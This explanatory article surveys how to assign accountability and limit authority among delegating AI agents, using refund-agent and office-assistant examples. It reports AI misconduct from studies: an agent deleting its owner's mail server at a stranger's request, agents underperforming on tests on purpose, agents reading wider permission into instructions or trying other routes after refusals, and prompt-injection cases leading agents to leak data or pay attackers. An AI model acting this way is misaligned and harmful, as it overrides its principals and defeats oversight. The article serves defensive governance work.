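# Assigning accountability and authority limits in multi-agent AI systems and agent marketplaces

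## What authority and accountability mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually through software tools, such as reading files, sending email, running code or placing orders. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, sometimes one that belongs to a different company, so a single result may depend on several systems with different owners. People who rely on these agents need to know what each one is allowed to do and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Companies have long faced the same problem with human staff. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, think much of that experience carries over, including narrow permissions for each role and checks on suppliers.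 Other practices assume that the workers are human and fail when they are not.

An ordinary office task shows the difficulty. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an assistant that books a meeting, summarises a financial report and emails the highlights to three people. It calls a calendar agent, a document agent and an email agent, each of which is a sub-agent, meaning an agent that receives part of a task from another. Suppose the report is confidential, and the email agent opens it to write its message. The user asked only for a summary, and the administrator who set up the email agent gave it a mailbox without considering the finance folder. The email agent can still open the file because the assistant passed on its own access with the request. Nobody explicitly authorised the email agent to read the report, and the logs may show only that one service called another.

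### Capability, authority and blame

Capability is what an agent is technically able to do. Authority is what someone entitled to permit it has permitted the agent to do. The email agent could read the report but, as far as anyone can tell, had no authority to do so. Good performance does not establish authority, as Bucci and Lu stress in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that works on identity standards. An agent may do a job flawlessly without any right to do it, and an agent that stays within its authority may still do damage if someone set the limits badly. People mostly distinguish the two without being told to. A clerk who finds the finance cabinet unlocked doesn't take that as permission to look inside. Software has only the checks that someone built into it, and where these are missing,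 its capability is the only limit on what it will do.

A working password or access token does not prove authority either. Bucci and Lu note that a credential may record that a system can perform a certain class of actions but omit the purposes and conditions attached to the original permission. The email agent might therefore hold a valid token for the finance folder and still lack the authority to open this report for this message.

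If the summary reaches someone who should not have it, people will ask who was responsible. "Responsible" can mean several things, one of which is having causally contributed. The leak required the user's request, the document agent's summary and the email agent's message, so all three contributed. But as the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility*, showing that someone was a cause doesn't show that they were the most important cause, let alone responsible for the whole outcome. An oil company executive may contribute less to a disaster than the workers on the rig and still deserve to be named among its main causes, because he neglected his duty.

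Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, correct it and accept the consequences. Liability is the narrower legal duty to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty. If all three recipients delete the message unread, there may be no loss to compensate, but the company still owes somebody an explanation of how its email agent came to read finance files.

The agent cannot fulfill that duty for it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares agents that run scientific computing jobs with a scientist in the same position. The scientist knows that a reckless change could damage her own future, so she is careful before anything goes wrong. When an agent makes such a change, the people around it bear the consequences. Reid and colleagues add that agents' identities are short-lived and that dismissal or a lawsuit cannot deter them. They conclude that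 every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

### Who might have to answer

Several parties could usually fill that role. The user makes the request, the developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use and sets its instructions and access. A sub-agent may have its own owner. Once agents hire one another or buy things, the candidates also include the marketplace operator, the merchant that takes the order and the provider that moves the money. These parties see very different parts of what happens.

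| Party | What it can usually see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request and the final result, seldom the steps between | The wording of the task, and any approval the system asks for |
| Deployer | The settings and logs of its own agents | Instructions, tools, access, and whether to use the agent at all |
| Developer | Test results before release, little of any particular task | Training, built-in limits and default settings |
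| Sub-agent's owner | The subtask that arrived and what its agent did with it | Its own agent's access, and the off switch |
| Marketplace operator | Listings and dealings on its own platform | Who may take part, and under what rules |
| Merchant | The order and the credentials that came with it | Whether to accept the order |
| Payment provider | The amount, the payer and the payee, seldom the reason for the purchase | Whether to let the payment through |

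One organisation may fill several of these roles. A company that builds an assistant for its own staff is developer, deployer and owner at once. When different organisations fill the roles, one can own an agent while another holds authority over it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the owner, who keeps an agent running and can shut it down, from the principal, who holds a mandate over it. A mandate is a recorded grant of authority that states the purpose, limits and expiry of what the agent may do. For example, a software vendor can run an agent under a customer's mandate, which the customer can withdraw, while the vendor can shut the agent down. In Ferreira's account, answerability rests with the principal while a mandate is in force and with the owner when there is none.

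### Why blame is hard to place

Long before today's AI agents, people who studied firms, governments and machines had described several ways responsibility can break down. One is the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to someone whose interests differ from its own and who may withhold information. A human travel agent who earns commission from one hotel chain may steer customers there, and an AI booking agent whose owner earns that commission could do the same. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) judge that most present AI agents have no such hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. A badly specified goal can produce much the same result without any agenda. Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem to change in kind once agents act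 for many different people and companies whose aims the other side cannot know.

Thompson (1980) described a "problem of many hands" in government: so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. A recent experiment with AI agents, reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), raised the same problem. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and unrestricted command of their own virtual computers. When a researcher who was not an agent's owner asked it to protect a secret, the agent deleted the owner's entire mail server. The paper lists five candidates for blame: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the framework that allowed unrestricted commands, and the provider of a model susceptible to this kind of pressure.

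Each of the humans on that list can blame the others. The most common excuse is that someone else would have done it anyway. Thompson answers that if this excuse clears one person, it clears everyone else in turn, leaving nobody responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome more exactly. Many people may have contributed to the loss of a mail server, but far fewer contributed to the agent being able to delete it without asking its owner, and they are the people who set or accepted the agent's permissions. He concedes that in large disasters the blame one can fairly assign to individuals often adds up to less than the harm.

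Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers both to the operator by providing a manual that describes how the machine will behave. This transfer fails if the machine keeps learning after it is sold. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody else controlled it, so nobody can justly be blamed. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* come close to this case because they could rewrite the files containing their own operating instructions.

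Researchers disagree about whether the gap is as deep as Matthias thought. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided it into four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. By contrast, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, within a formal model of people and agents acting together, that past a certain level of agent autonomy there may be no party with both enough causal involvement and enough knowledge to bear meaningful responsibility. This result concerns responsibility based on causation and knowledge, so a contract or a law can still name in advance who will pay. Matthias observes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

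Sometimes the wrong person is blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for human operators who take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error. An employee who clicks "approve" on the assistant's email, without any way to see which files the email agent opened, is in a similar position. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into chains of agents only to absorb liability.

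### Responsibility should follow authority

Tying responsibility to authority is the obvious remedy both for the responsibility gap, where nobody answers for an outcome, and for the crumple zone, where the person who answers could have done little to change it. Each party would answer to the extent that it granted authority, held it or could have limited it. Most people would accept this principle in general terms, but it can be read in two ways that lead to different conclusions.

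On the narrow reading, an agent's owner is accountable only for what the agent does within the authority it was granted. On the wide reading, whoever grants broad authority is accountable for more, including misuse that such broad authority made likely. The choice between these readings hardly matters as long as the agent stays within its authority. For example, if the company tells its email agent to read the report and send it to three people, and one of the addresses is wrong, the company is accountable on either reading.

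Now suppose the agent exceeds its grant. The company has connected the email agent to the entire shared drive, with a written instruction to open only the files a user attaches, and the agent opens the confidential report anyway. Under the narrow reading, the company is not accountable, because the agent did something the instruction ruled out. Under the wide reading, the company is accountable, because it gave the agent access to the whole drive when one folder would have been enough. Part of the disagreement is over whether the grant was the written instruction or the access the company actually switched on.

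The argument for the narrow reading is fairness. A party that forbade an act and had no practical way to prevent it lacks the control that Matthias thinks responsibility requires, and a company can plan for obligations when it knows their limits. But the narrow reading rewards companies for setting limits they don't enforce. A company could easily write a strict instruction, leave the drive open, and disclaim responsibility for whatever followed. The injured party would be left with a claim against a piece of software. Ferreira's rule doesn't obviously help, since it depends on whether a mandate is in force, and this agent has a valid mandate but has exceeded it.

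Thompson's account of negligence best supports the wide reading. On that account, an executive is negligent if he should have known that a subordinate would probably make a certain kind of mistake, even if he did not foresee the particular one. Deployers of agents are now in that position. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. They explain that a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell an order from other text it reads. A company that knows this and still connects an agent to the whole drive can hardly claim to be surprised when the agent makes this kind of mistake.

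The wide reading sets no clear limit on who is answerable. The framework's developers and the model's provider could also have limited the agent that deleted the mail server, and holding everyone who might have set a limit answerable brings back the problem of many hands. The wide reading may also turn a small customer into a crumple zone for only accepting a vendor's default settings. It seems most convincing against a party that actually chose how much access to give and could have given less. Courts have their own doctrines for deciding when an unauthorised act still binds the principal, and these do not fully match either reading.

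### What several agents add

All of this arises even with one agent. How much several agents add to it depends on how companies connect them, and so far most connect them cautiously. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found few systems of deliberately coordinated agents outside software development. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, and that agent passed the full context to the next.

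When a system does not pass everything on, context is lost first. For example, the user knows that the highlights are for the board, but the email agent may receive only a text and three addresses. Bucci and Lu think unwritten expectations like this will disappear most often at the boundary between organisations, where they are hardest to make machine-readable. Tomašev and colleagues see a further risk in agents that comply with any request that breaks no explicit rule, because in a long chain each agent forwards a slightly mistaken instruction without questioning it. Attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as agents pass it on, limits the damage but does not restore the lost purpose.

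More agents can also mean more owners. A company that owns every agent in a chain can inspect and change any of them. Once a supplier's agent joins, the company depends on an agreement with the supplier, and on the open internet there may be no agreement. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C, so A cannot directly check C's work or hold C liable. It is easier to influence another owner's agent than to control it. In *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider persuaded one agent to adopt a "constitution" that the outsider could keep editing. That agent then shared the link, unprompted, with a second agent whose owner had given the outsider no permissions.

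The usual safeguard, a person who watches and steps in, is weaker when agents act quickly. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents before anyone can intervene, and that copies of one agent will share its flaws and may fail together. When a reviewer could not have acted in time, the people who decided beforehand what the agents could do without review are better candidates for blame.

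The hardest cases are those in which no step looks wrong. In O'Reilly's example, an agent with permission to read quarterly revenue figures asks a charting agent for a graph. The charting agent calls an outside service to draw it, which sends the figures outside the company. Each agent acted within its scope as it understood it, yet no human would have approved the result. Attackers can produce the same effect deliberately by splitting a harmful task into pieces that look harmless to the agents that receive them. On the narrow reading, each owner can show that its agent stayed within its granted authority, so nobody is accountable for the leak. On the wide reading, the party that connected the agents and let the data flow between them can be held accountable, provided that a single party did so and could see what the connections allowed.

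## Setting the limits of one agent's authority

A deployer decides what its agent can access before the agent does any work, and those choices are easiest to examine with one agent and one owner. If an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds, someone at the shop should list the acts the task needs, rate the harm each could do, set a limit for each, decide which need a person's approval, set a date when the authority expires, and name the person who answers for the result. The steps should be taken in this order because a shop that begins with a spending cap may never notice that its agent can also change customers' addresses.

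### Listing and rating the acts

A list of tools is not enough to limit an agent's authority, because one tool may allow many acts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents that work through an ordinary computer and browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person at the same computer could do, which is too much to list. The shop can more easily limit an agent whose only payment tool refunds the card that paid.

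Software that relies on tool descriptions can also misclassify tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. In a simulation of rules that each banned one category, the software missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others, even though the descriptions were ordinary and not written to deceive. Somebody who knows the payment system should check the categories by hand.

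Tomašev and colleagues offer eleven traits for rating a task, and four are most useful here. Criticality is how bad a failure would be. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the task's effects, and verifiability is how easily someone can tell whether the agent got it right. Contextuality is how much outside information the task needs and how sensitive that information is. The shop's ratings might look like this.

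| Act | Criticality | Reversibility | Verifiability | Context needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Low | Nothing to undo, unless details reach the wrong person | Easy | Name and purchases |
| Email the customer | Low to moderate | None once sent | Easy to read, harder to check for careless promises | The conversation so far |
| Refund the card that paid | Moderate | Difficult | Easy if the goods have come back | Order and warehouse records |
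| Refund another account | High | Very difficult | Hard, since someone must establish whose account it is | Identity and bank details |

Tomašev and colleagues give no formula for combining the ratings. Averaging them would be a mistake, because an act that is cheap and easy to check can still be impossible to undo. Yan's software takes a safer approach and applies the strictest restriction when several cover the same act.

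In one of IMDA's case studies, for example, Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored every type of request to its own IT help desk on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licences but gives no error rates.

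Dayos also classes requests for access as fully reversible, which seems optimistic. The company can withdraw access granted by mistake, but it can't recall what someone copied before the next audit, so how reversible the mistake is depends on how soon anyone notices it.

IMDA also asks how likely a failure is, which depends partly on who can reach the agent. A refund agent reads messages from strangers, and any message may contain instructions meant to fool it. This raises the risk of every action in the table, including the lookup, which seems harmless.

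### Choosing a limit

There are several kinds of limit, and each leaves a gap that another can partly close.

| Limit | For the refund agent | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | May refund the card that paid, may not change addresses | A permitted refund to someone who kept the goods |
| Value cap | No refund above $200 | Many small wrong refunds, or a large one split into parts |
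| Rate cap | No more than 125 refunds an hour | A few large wrong refunds, or a slow leak |
| Purpose limit | Only for goods that came back or never arrived | A false story that fits the purpose |
| Escalation condition | Ask a person if the customer has had three refunds this month | Any danger for which nobody wrote a condition |

Purpose limits are the hardest to enforce, because software can check an amount more easily than a reason. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and propose sending it. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, but the message would break the user's rule.

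The proposed remedy is a monitor that records which sources the agent used to build each file and checks the result against the user's rule. In tests with one agent, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% when the monitor could block actions. A purpose limit can therefore work if someone translates it into facts that software can trace. For a refund, the fact might be a warehouse scan of the returned goods.

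IMDA recommends using software to block forbidden acts where possible, rather than telling the agent not to do them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them wider permission than intended. Tomašev and colleagues use the management theory term "zone of indifference" for the range of requests that an agent carries out without question because no explicit rule forbids them. They want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request looks ambiguous. Until agents do this reliably, the shop needs limits that work even when the agent doesn't notice a problem.

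If software blocks every action outside an agent's written mandate, there is also no dispute over whether the company granted the authority it wrote down or the access it enabled, because the two are the same.

An agent's limits can change as its reputation grows. Tomašev and colleagues describe "graduated authority", in which an agent with little record of good work faces value caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. They note that an agent can cheat by building its reputation on easy, low-risk jobs. Ten thousand correct refunds of $20 are weak evidence of how the agent will treat a claim for $900, so the shop should loosen limits separately for each kind of act.

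They also distinguish standing permission, which an agent holds all the time, from just-in-time permission, which it receives for one task and loses when the task ends. Standing permission suits minor acts that are easy to undo. They recommend just-in-time permission for serious acts, with a person's approval where appropriate. The refund agent could hold standing permission to look up orders but receive permission to pay a different account only for a specific refund. A fraudster could then misuse that permission only by fooling the agent during that refund.

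This is a proposal, and the paper contains no experiments. The distinctions are sensible and mostly familiar from computer security, but the paper provides no evidence that graduated authority reduces harm, or for how much freedom an agent should get for a given amount of good work.

### What a cap does to the worst case

Suppose the agent makes 2,000 refunds a day, averaging $40 each and totaling $80,000, and 0.5% of them are wrong. If those ten wrong refunds are of average size and the shop recovers none of the money, its expected loss is $400 a day, which it may find acceptable.

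The $400 figure holds only if the agent keeps making mistakes at its usual rate. A fraudster might find wording that fools it every time, or an update might break its check on returned goods, and then most of its refunds could be wrong. A daily cap of $90,000 leaves some room for a busy day, but in the worst case the agent wrongly pays out the whole $90,000 before the cap stops it, equal to 225 days of ordinary losses.

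Now suppose the shop sets an hourly cap of $5,000, and someone checks the agent at the end of each hour and stops it if anything is wrong. The worst case falls to $5,000, or twelve and a half days of ordinary losses. Most of the improvement comes from the check, because without it the agent could pay out $5,000 every hour, or $120,000 in a day, which is more than the daily cap allows. The shop should therefore keep both caps.

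The checks also have to coincide with the cap's resets. If the cap resets on the hour but the checks happen at half past, the agent can spend $5,000 just before the reset and another $5,000 just after it, so $10,000 may go out between checks. The checker also needs to compare payments with the goods scanned at the warehouse. The agent normally pays out about $3,300 an hour, so a total of $5,000 might only suggest a busy hour, but the comparison would reveal the fault.

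If customers send nearly all their requests during ten daytime hours, ordinary refunds come to about $8,000 an hour, and a tight cap will delay legitimate ones. The shop could raise the cap in the daytime and check every half hour instead.

### Human approval under load

Acts that no cap or rule handles well usually need a person's approval. If 3% of refunds need it, a person reviews 60 a day. Choosing those 60 at random would achieve very little, since they would include about one wrong refund every three days. IMDA suggests asking for approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual acts, which for the shop means large refunds, refunds to a different account and refunds to customers with a suspicious number of claims.

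In management theory, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but they don't give a number. When Hossain and colleagues gave people a full record of what an agent had done, the median decision took 38.6 seconds. As a rough estimate for the shop, reviewing 60 refunds at that pace would take about 39 minutes, and reviewing all 2,000 would take more than 21 hours.

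Even reviewers who make few decisions miss many violations. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Half of the requests would have broken the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
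| Those details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants who saw more information gave fewer unsafe approvals. After adjustment, the last display had 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the plain log, but this difference may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Each group had only 20 people, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

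Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages. The people who had to approve or block every action approved 40.4% of those seven. This figure may slightly overstate their mistakes, since almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved about 32%.

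In a second group, a language model screened the actions and referred the doubtful ones to a person. It referred all seven, and people still approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action, although Yan recruited some of its members later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so if the shop already knows that its agent should never pay a stranger's account, it should choose "never".

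Neither experiment varied the workload, and the sessions were short, around 11 minutes in Yan's and 20 in the other. Bad requests were also far more common than in a real refund queue, where a reviewer may approve hundreds of good refunds before seeing a bad one. I expect real reviewers to do worse, but these studies cannot show that.

The evidence about review load comes mostly from people's own accounts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One refused several requests, saw the agent try another route each time, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved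 automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Because the paper covers only cases of harm, it can't show how often tired reviewers make mistakes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests why reviewing an agent's actions is so tiring. For each decision, the reviewer has to judge the action as an expert would, foresee its side effects, and remember the agent's plan and everything it has done so far. Reid and colleagues call the result "oversight saturation" and warn that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

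Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue might affect a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. On the same assumptions, the shop's reviewer would have a 30% chance of catching a wrong refund on the sixtieth review. Turan assumed this decline rather than measuring it in people, and a real reviewer could take breaks. But if people tire in roughly this way, more review can make a system less safe.

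The shop should therefore ask for approval sparingly, show the reviewer the order and the return record, and rely on its caps to limit the damage in the worst case. Otherwise, a reviewer with 16 seconds and a one-line prompt will be blamed for mistakes they had little chance to catch.

### Setting an expiry and naming a person

An agent's authority tends to outlast the reason for it when it has no end date. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by two of its staff members, describes companies that give agents long-lived digital keys because this is the quickest way to get the agents working. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

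IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authority to a fixed time or a single session. Its case study of Terminal 3, a data privacy company, shows how this can work for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that covers only that run. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

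In Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's cases, a user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, even though a command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by having the assistant ask again when something suspicious is added to a familiar command. For the refund agent, a one-month term would be reasonable, ending sooner if the shop changes the model or its returns policy, since the original ratings may no longer apply. Ending authority early is harder once the agent has passed some of it to others.

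The mandate should also state what counts as doing the job properly. *An Accountability-Based Architectural Tactic for Agent Cooperation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Becattini, Verdecchia and Vicario) does this with "operating scopes", which attach measurable duties and constraints to a working relationship between agents. The record names a commissioner, which delegates or oversees the work, and a responsible agent. One duty in the paper's example is minimum unit test coverage of 0.85, meaning automatic tests must run at least 85% of the code an agent writes. The paper also presents a proof of concept built with a team of software agents.

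The refund agent's duties might be to answer 95% of requests within a day and to keep wrong refunds below 0.5% in a monthly audit. The shop needs both targets, because an agent judged only on speed can meet its target by approving every refund. Measures like these can also mislead, as when tests run every line of code without checking that any of it works.

The shop still has to name an accountable person, because both parties in an operating scope can be agents, and an agent can't accept the consequences of a failure. In another IMDA case, PwC Singapore divides the work on a report-writing system among several teams. One advises on risk, another builds and monitors the system, and the users check each draft. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight.

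That person needs the power to change the limits. At the shop, the refunds manager should be able to lower the cap without waiting for the engineers. The manager should also be able to stop the agent, and Ferreira thinks every agent's owner must be able to do this.

### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance is at very different stages in Singapore and the United States. The framework from Singapore's IMDA, updated to version 1.5 in May 2026, covers most of the steps above. It recommends giving each agent a separate identity and only the access its job requires, and recording who authorised it. It also recommends that people not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, if a junior clerk may refund up to $100, an agent working for that clerk should have the same limit.

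NIST has not yet issued a finished guideline. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, contains questions, such as whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or should change with the task. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, puts the number of formal responses at more than 600. In mid-November the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". (NIST now writes SI, for "Super Intelligence", where it used to write AI.)

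The NIST post on identity agrees with Singapore's IMDA about narrow, short-lived access and separate identities for agents, but it is more wary of human approval. It compares an agent that often asks for approval to attackers who send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim taps "allow", and warns that people who approve by reflex no longer provide the accountability that approval was meant to create. IMDA recognises the same danger but keeps approval as a central safeguard and tells companies to audit it. A low rejection rate or very quick decisions may mean that reviewers are no longer reading the requests.

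The rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own. If 0.5% of the refunds in the queue are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects one in 200, which is almost the same rate as someone who approves everything. The shop could learn more by adding a few refunds it knows are wrong, with the payment disabled, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

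## Passing authority from one agent to another

Even an agent with carefully limited authority may need help from other agents. Someone must then decide how much of its authority they receive, and software must enforce that limit. Companies mostly enforce it with passwords, keys and access tokens, which engineers designed for one person or program at a time.

### Why ordinary credentials fail

The O'Reilly article describes three agents that share a service account, an account that belongs to software rather than to a person. The company can see from the logs that the account deleted a record, for example, but not which agent did it or who asked. Bucci and Lu think people resort to sharing accounts when their systems don't let them pass on a narrower permission than the one they hold.

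Sharing also widens access, which is how the office assistant's email agent could open the confidential report. Giving every agent its own narrow account would fix both faults, but an outsider could still trick a trusted agent into misusing its legitimate access. Norm Hardy named this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In his example, a compiler, which is a program that translates code, had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging notes in the same file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

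The same thing can happen to an AI agent. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that reads a transaction record in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send the attacker money. The agent is authorized to make payments, so it passes a check on its identity and permissions.

A possible remedy in Hardy's case is the capability token, an unforgeable object that names one resource and carries permission to use it. ("Capability" here refers to permission, not technical ability.) If the compiler could write only with a token supplied by the user, the user could not have made it write to the billing file, because the user had no token for that file.

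### The overlap rule

The rule of attenuation needs a precise form before software can enforce it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, provides one. An agent's scope S has four parts: the resources it may touch (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the pairs of actions it may not combine in one session (X), such as reading a confidential document and emailing an outsider. Two scopes combine like this:

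S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sign ∩ keeps only what appears on both lists, and ∪ keeps everything that appears on either. A permission therefore survives only if both scopes contain it, while prohibitions accumulate. Each agent in a chain receives

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the agent, pᵢ₋₁ is whoever delegated to it, and S_role(pᵢ) is the scope that goes with the agent's own job. In words, an agent's authority is the overlap between its delegator's authority and its role. An overlap can't contain anything that was missing from either list, so authority never widens, however long the chain becomes.

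A scope limits the kinds of action an agent may take but not how much it may do. For that, Muruaga adds six ceilings.

| Ceiling | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How many times agents may pass the authority on |
| Cumulative blast radius | The total damage score of what the agents touch |
| Irreversible effects | Acts that nobody can undo, such as bank transfers |
| Sensitivity class | How sensitive the data may be |
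| Cross-domain composition | Combining actions from different domains |
| Compute cost | The computing the session may use |

Infrastructure outside the model works out each scope, sets the ceilings when the session starts and keeps the running counts. The agents cannot negotiate any of these. A gateway between the agents and their tools checks every proposed action, and refuses it if any check fails or if the gateway cannot store a record of it. People still choose the roles and the numerical limits. On the wide reading of responsibility, it makes sense to question whoever configured them when a sub-agent turns out to have had too much access.

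In Muruaga's illustration of damage scores, a calendar entry scores 0.14, an email to an outsider 0.78, and a business's main database 0.88. By default, each delegation cuts the ceiling to 70% of the previous one. If the user starts with a ceiling of 1.0, the orchestrator gets 0.7, which is too low to email outsiders, and its sub-agent gets 0.49.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one step to the next. The proof requires every agent to start from the amount its delegator has already used up, since otherwise each delegation would reset that amount.

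### A worked chain

Suppose a user grants an orchestrator access to her calendar and mail, along with $1,000 to spend. The orchestrator's role covers only calendar and spending. It hires a sub-agent whose role covers mail and spending up to $300.

None of Muruaga's ceilings limits the money agents pay out, since compute cost is only the price of running them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) supplies a suitable rule, under which a delegated agent gets the smaller of its own cap and the amount its delegator has left.

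| | Calendar | Mail | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's grant | Yes | Yes | $1,000 |
| Orchestrator's role | Yes | No | No cap of its own |
| **Orchestrator's authority** | Yes | No | $1,000 |
| Sub-agent's role | No | Yes | $300 |
| **Sub-agent's authority** | No | No | $300 |

The sub-agent ends up with $300 and no mail access. The user allowed mail and the sub-agent's role includes it, but the orchestrator had no mail access to pass on. If the user wants the sub-agent to send mail, she has to delegate to it directly or have someone add mail access to the orchestrator's role.

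The overlap rule can be awkward when an agent passes on a task it isn't allowed to do itself. O'Reilly describes a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. Ideally, only the banking agent can move money. Under the overlap rule, though, if the bookkeeping agent lacks banking authority, the banking agent loses it too. The company would have to give the bookkeeping agent a power it should never use, or find a way for it to pass on a permission it can't exercise itself.

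Suppose the orchestrator hires four of these sub-agents at once. For each one, software compares the orchestrator's $1,000 limit with the sub-agent's $300 limit and grants the $300. Each delegation follows the rule, but together the four sub-agents can spend $1,200, which is $200 more than the orchestrator's own limit.

Tripathi and colleagues close this gap with a further condition. Whatever the orchestrator keeps, plus everything it hands out, must not exceed what it has left:

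b(own) + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≤ $1,000

The orchestrator could give three sub-agents $300 each and the fourth $100, or give all four $250 each. The software has to check the balance and reserve each share in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous delegations could both be granted the same last $300.

Money reserved for a sub-agent sits idle if the sub-agent doesn't need it. The four sub-agents could instead draw on a shared $1,000, with a gateway that keeps a running total and checks each purchase against both the sub-agent's $300 cap and the amount left. This avoids idle reserves, but no sub-agent can buy anything while the running total is unavailable, and if three spend $300 each, the fourth has only $100.

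Muruaga's proof covers only a single chain of delegation, so it does not rule out the same problem among sub-agents working in parallel. Tripathi and colleagues have not yet tested their condition on agents that branch and run in parallel.

### Building the rule into software

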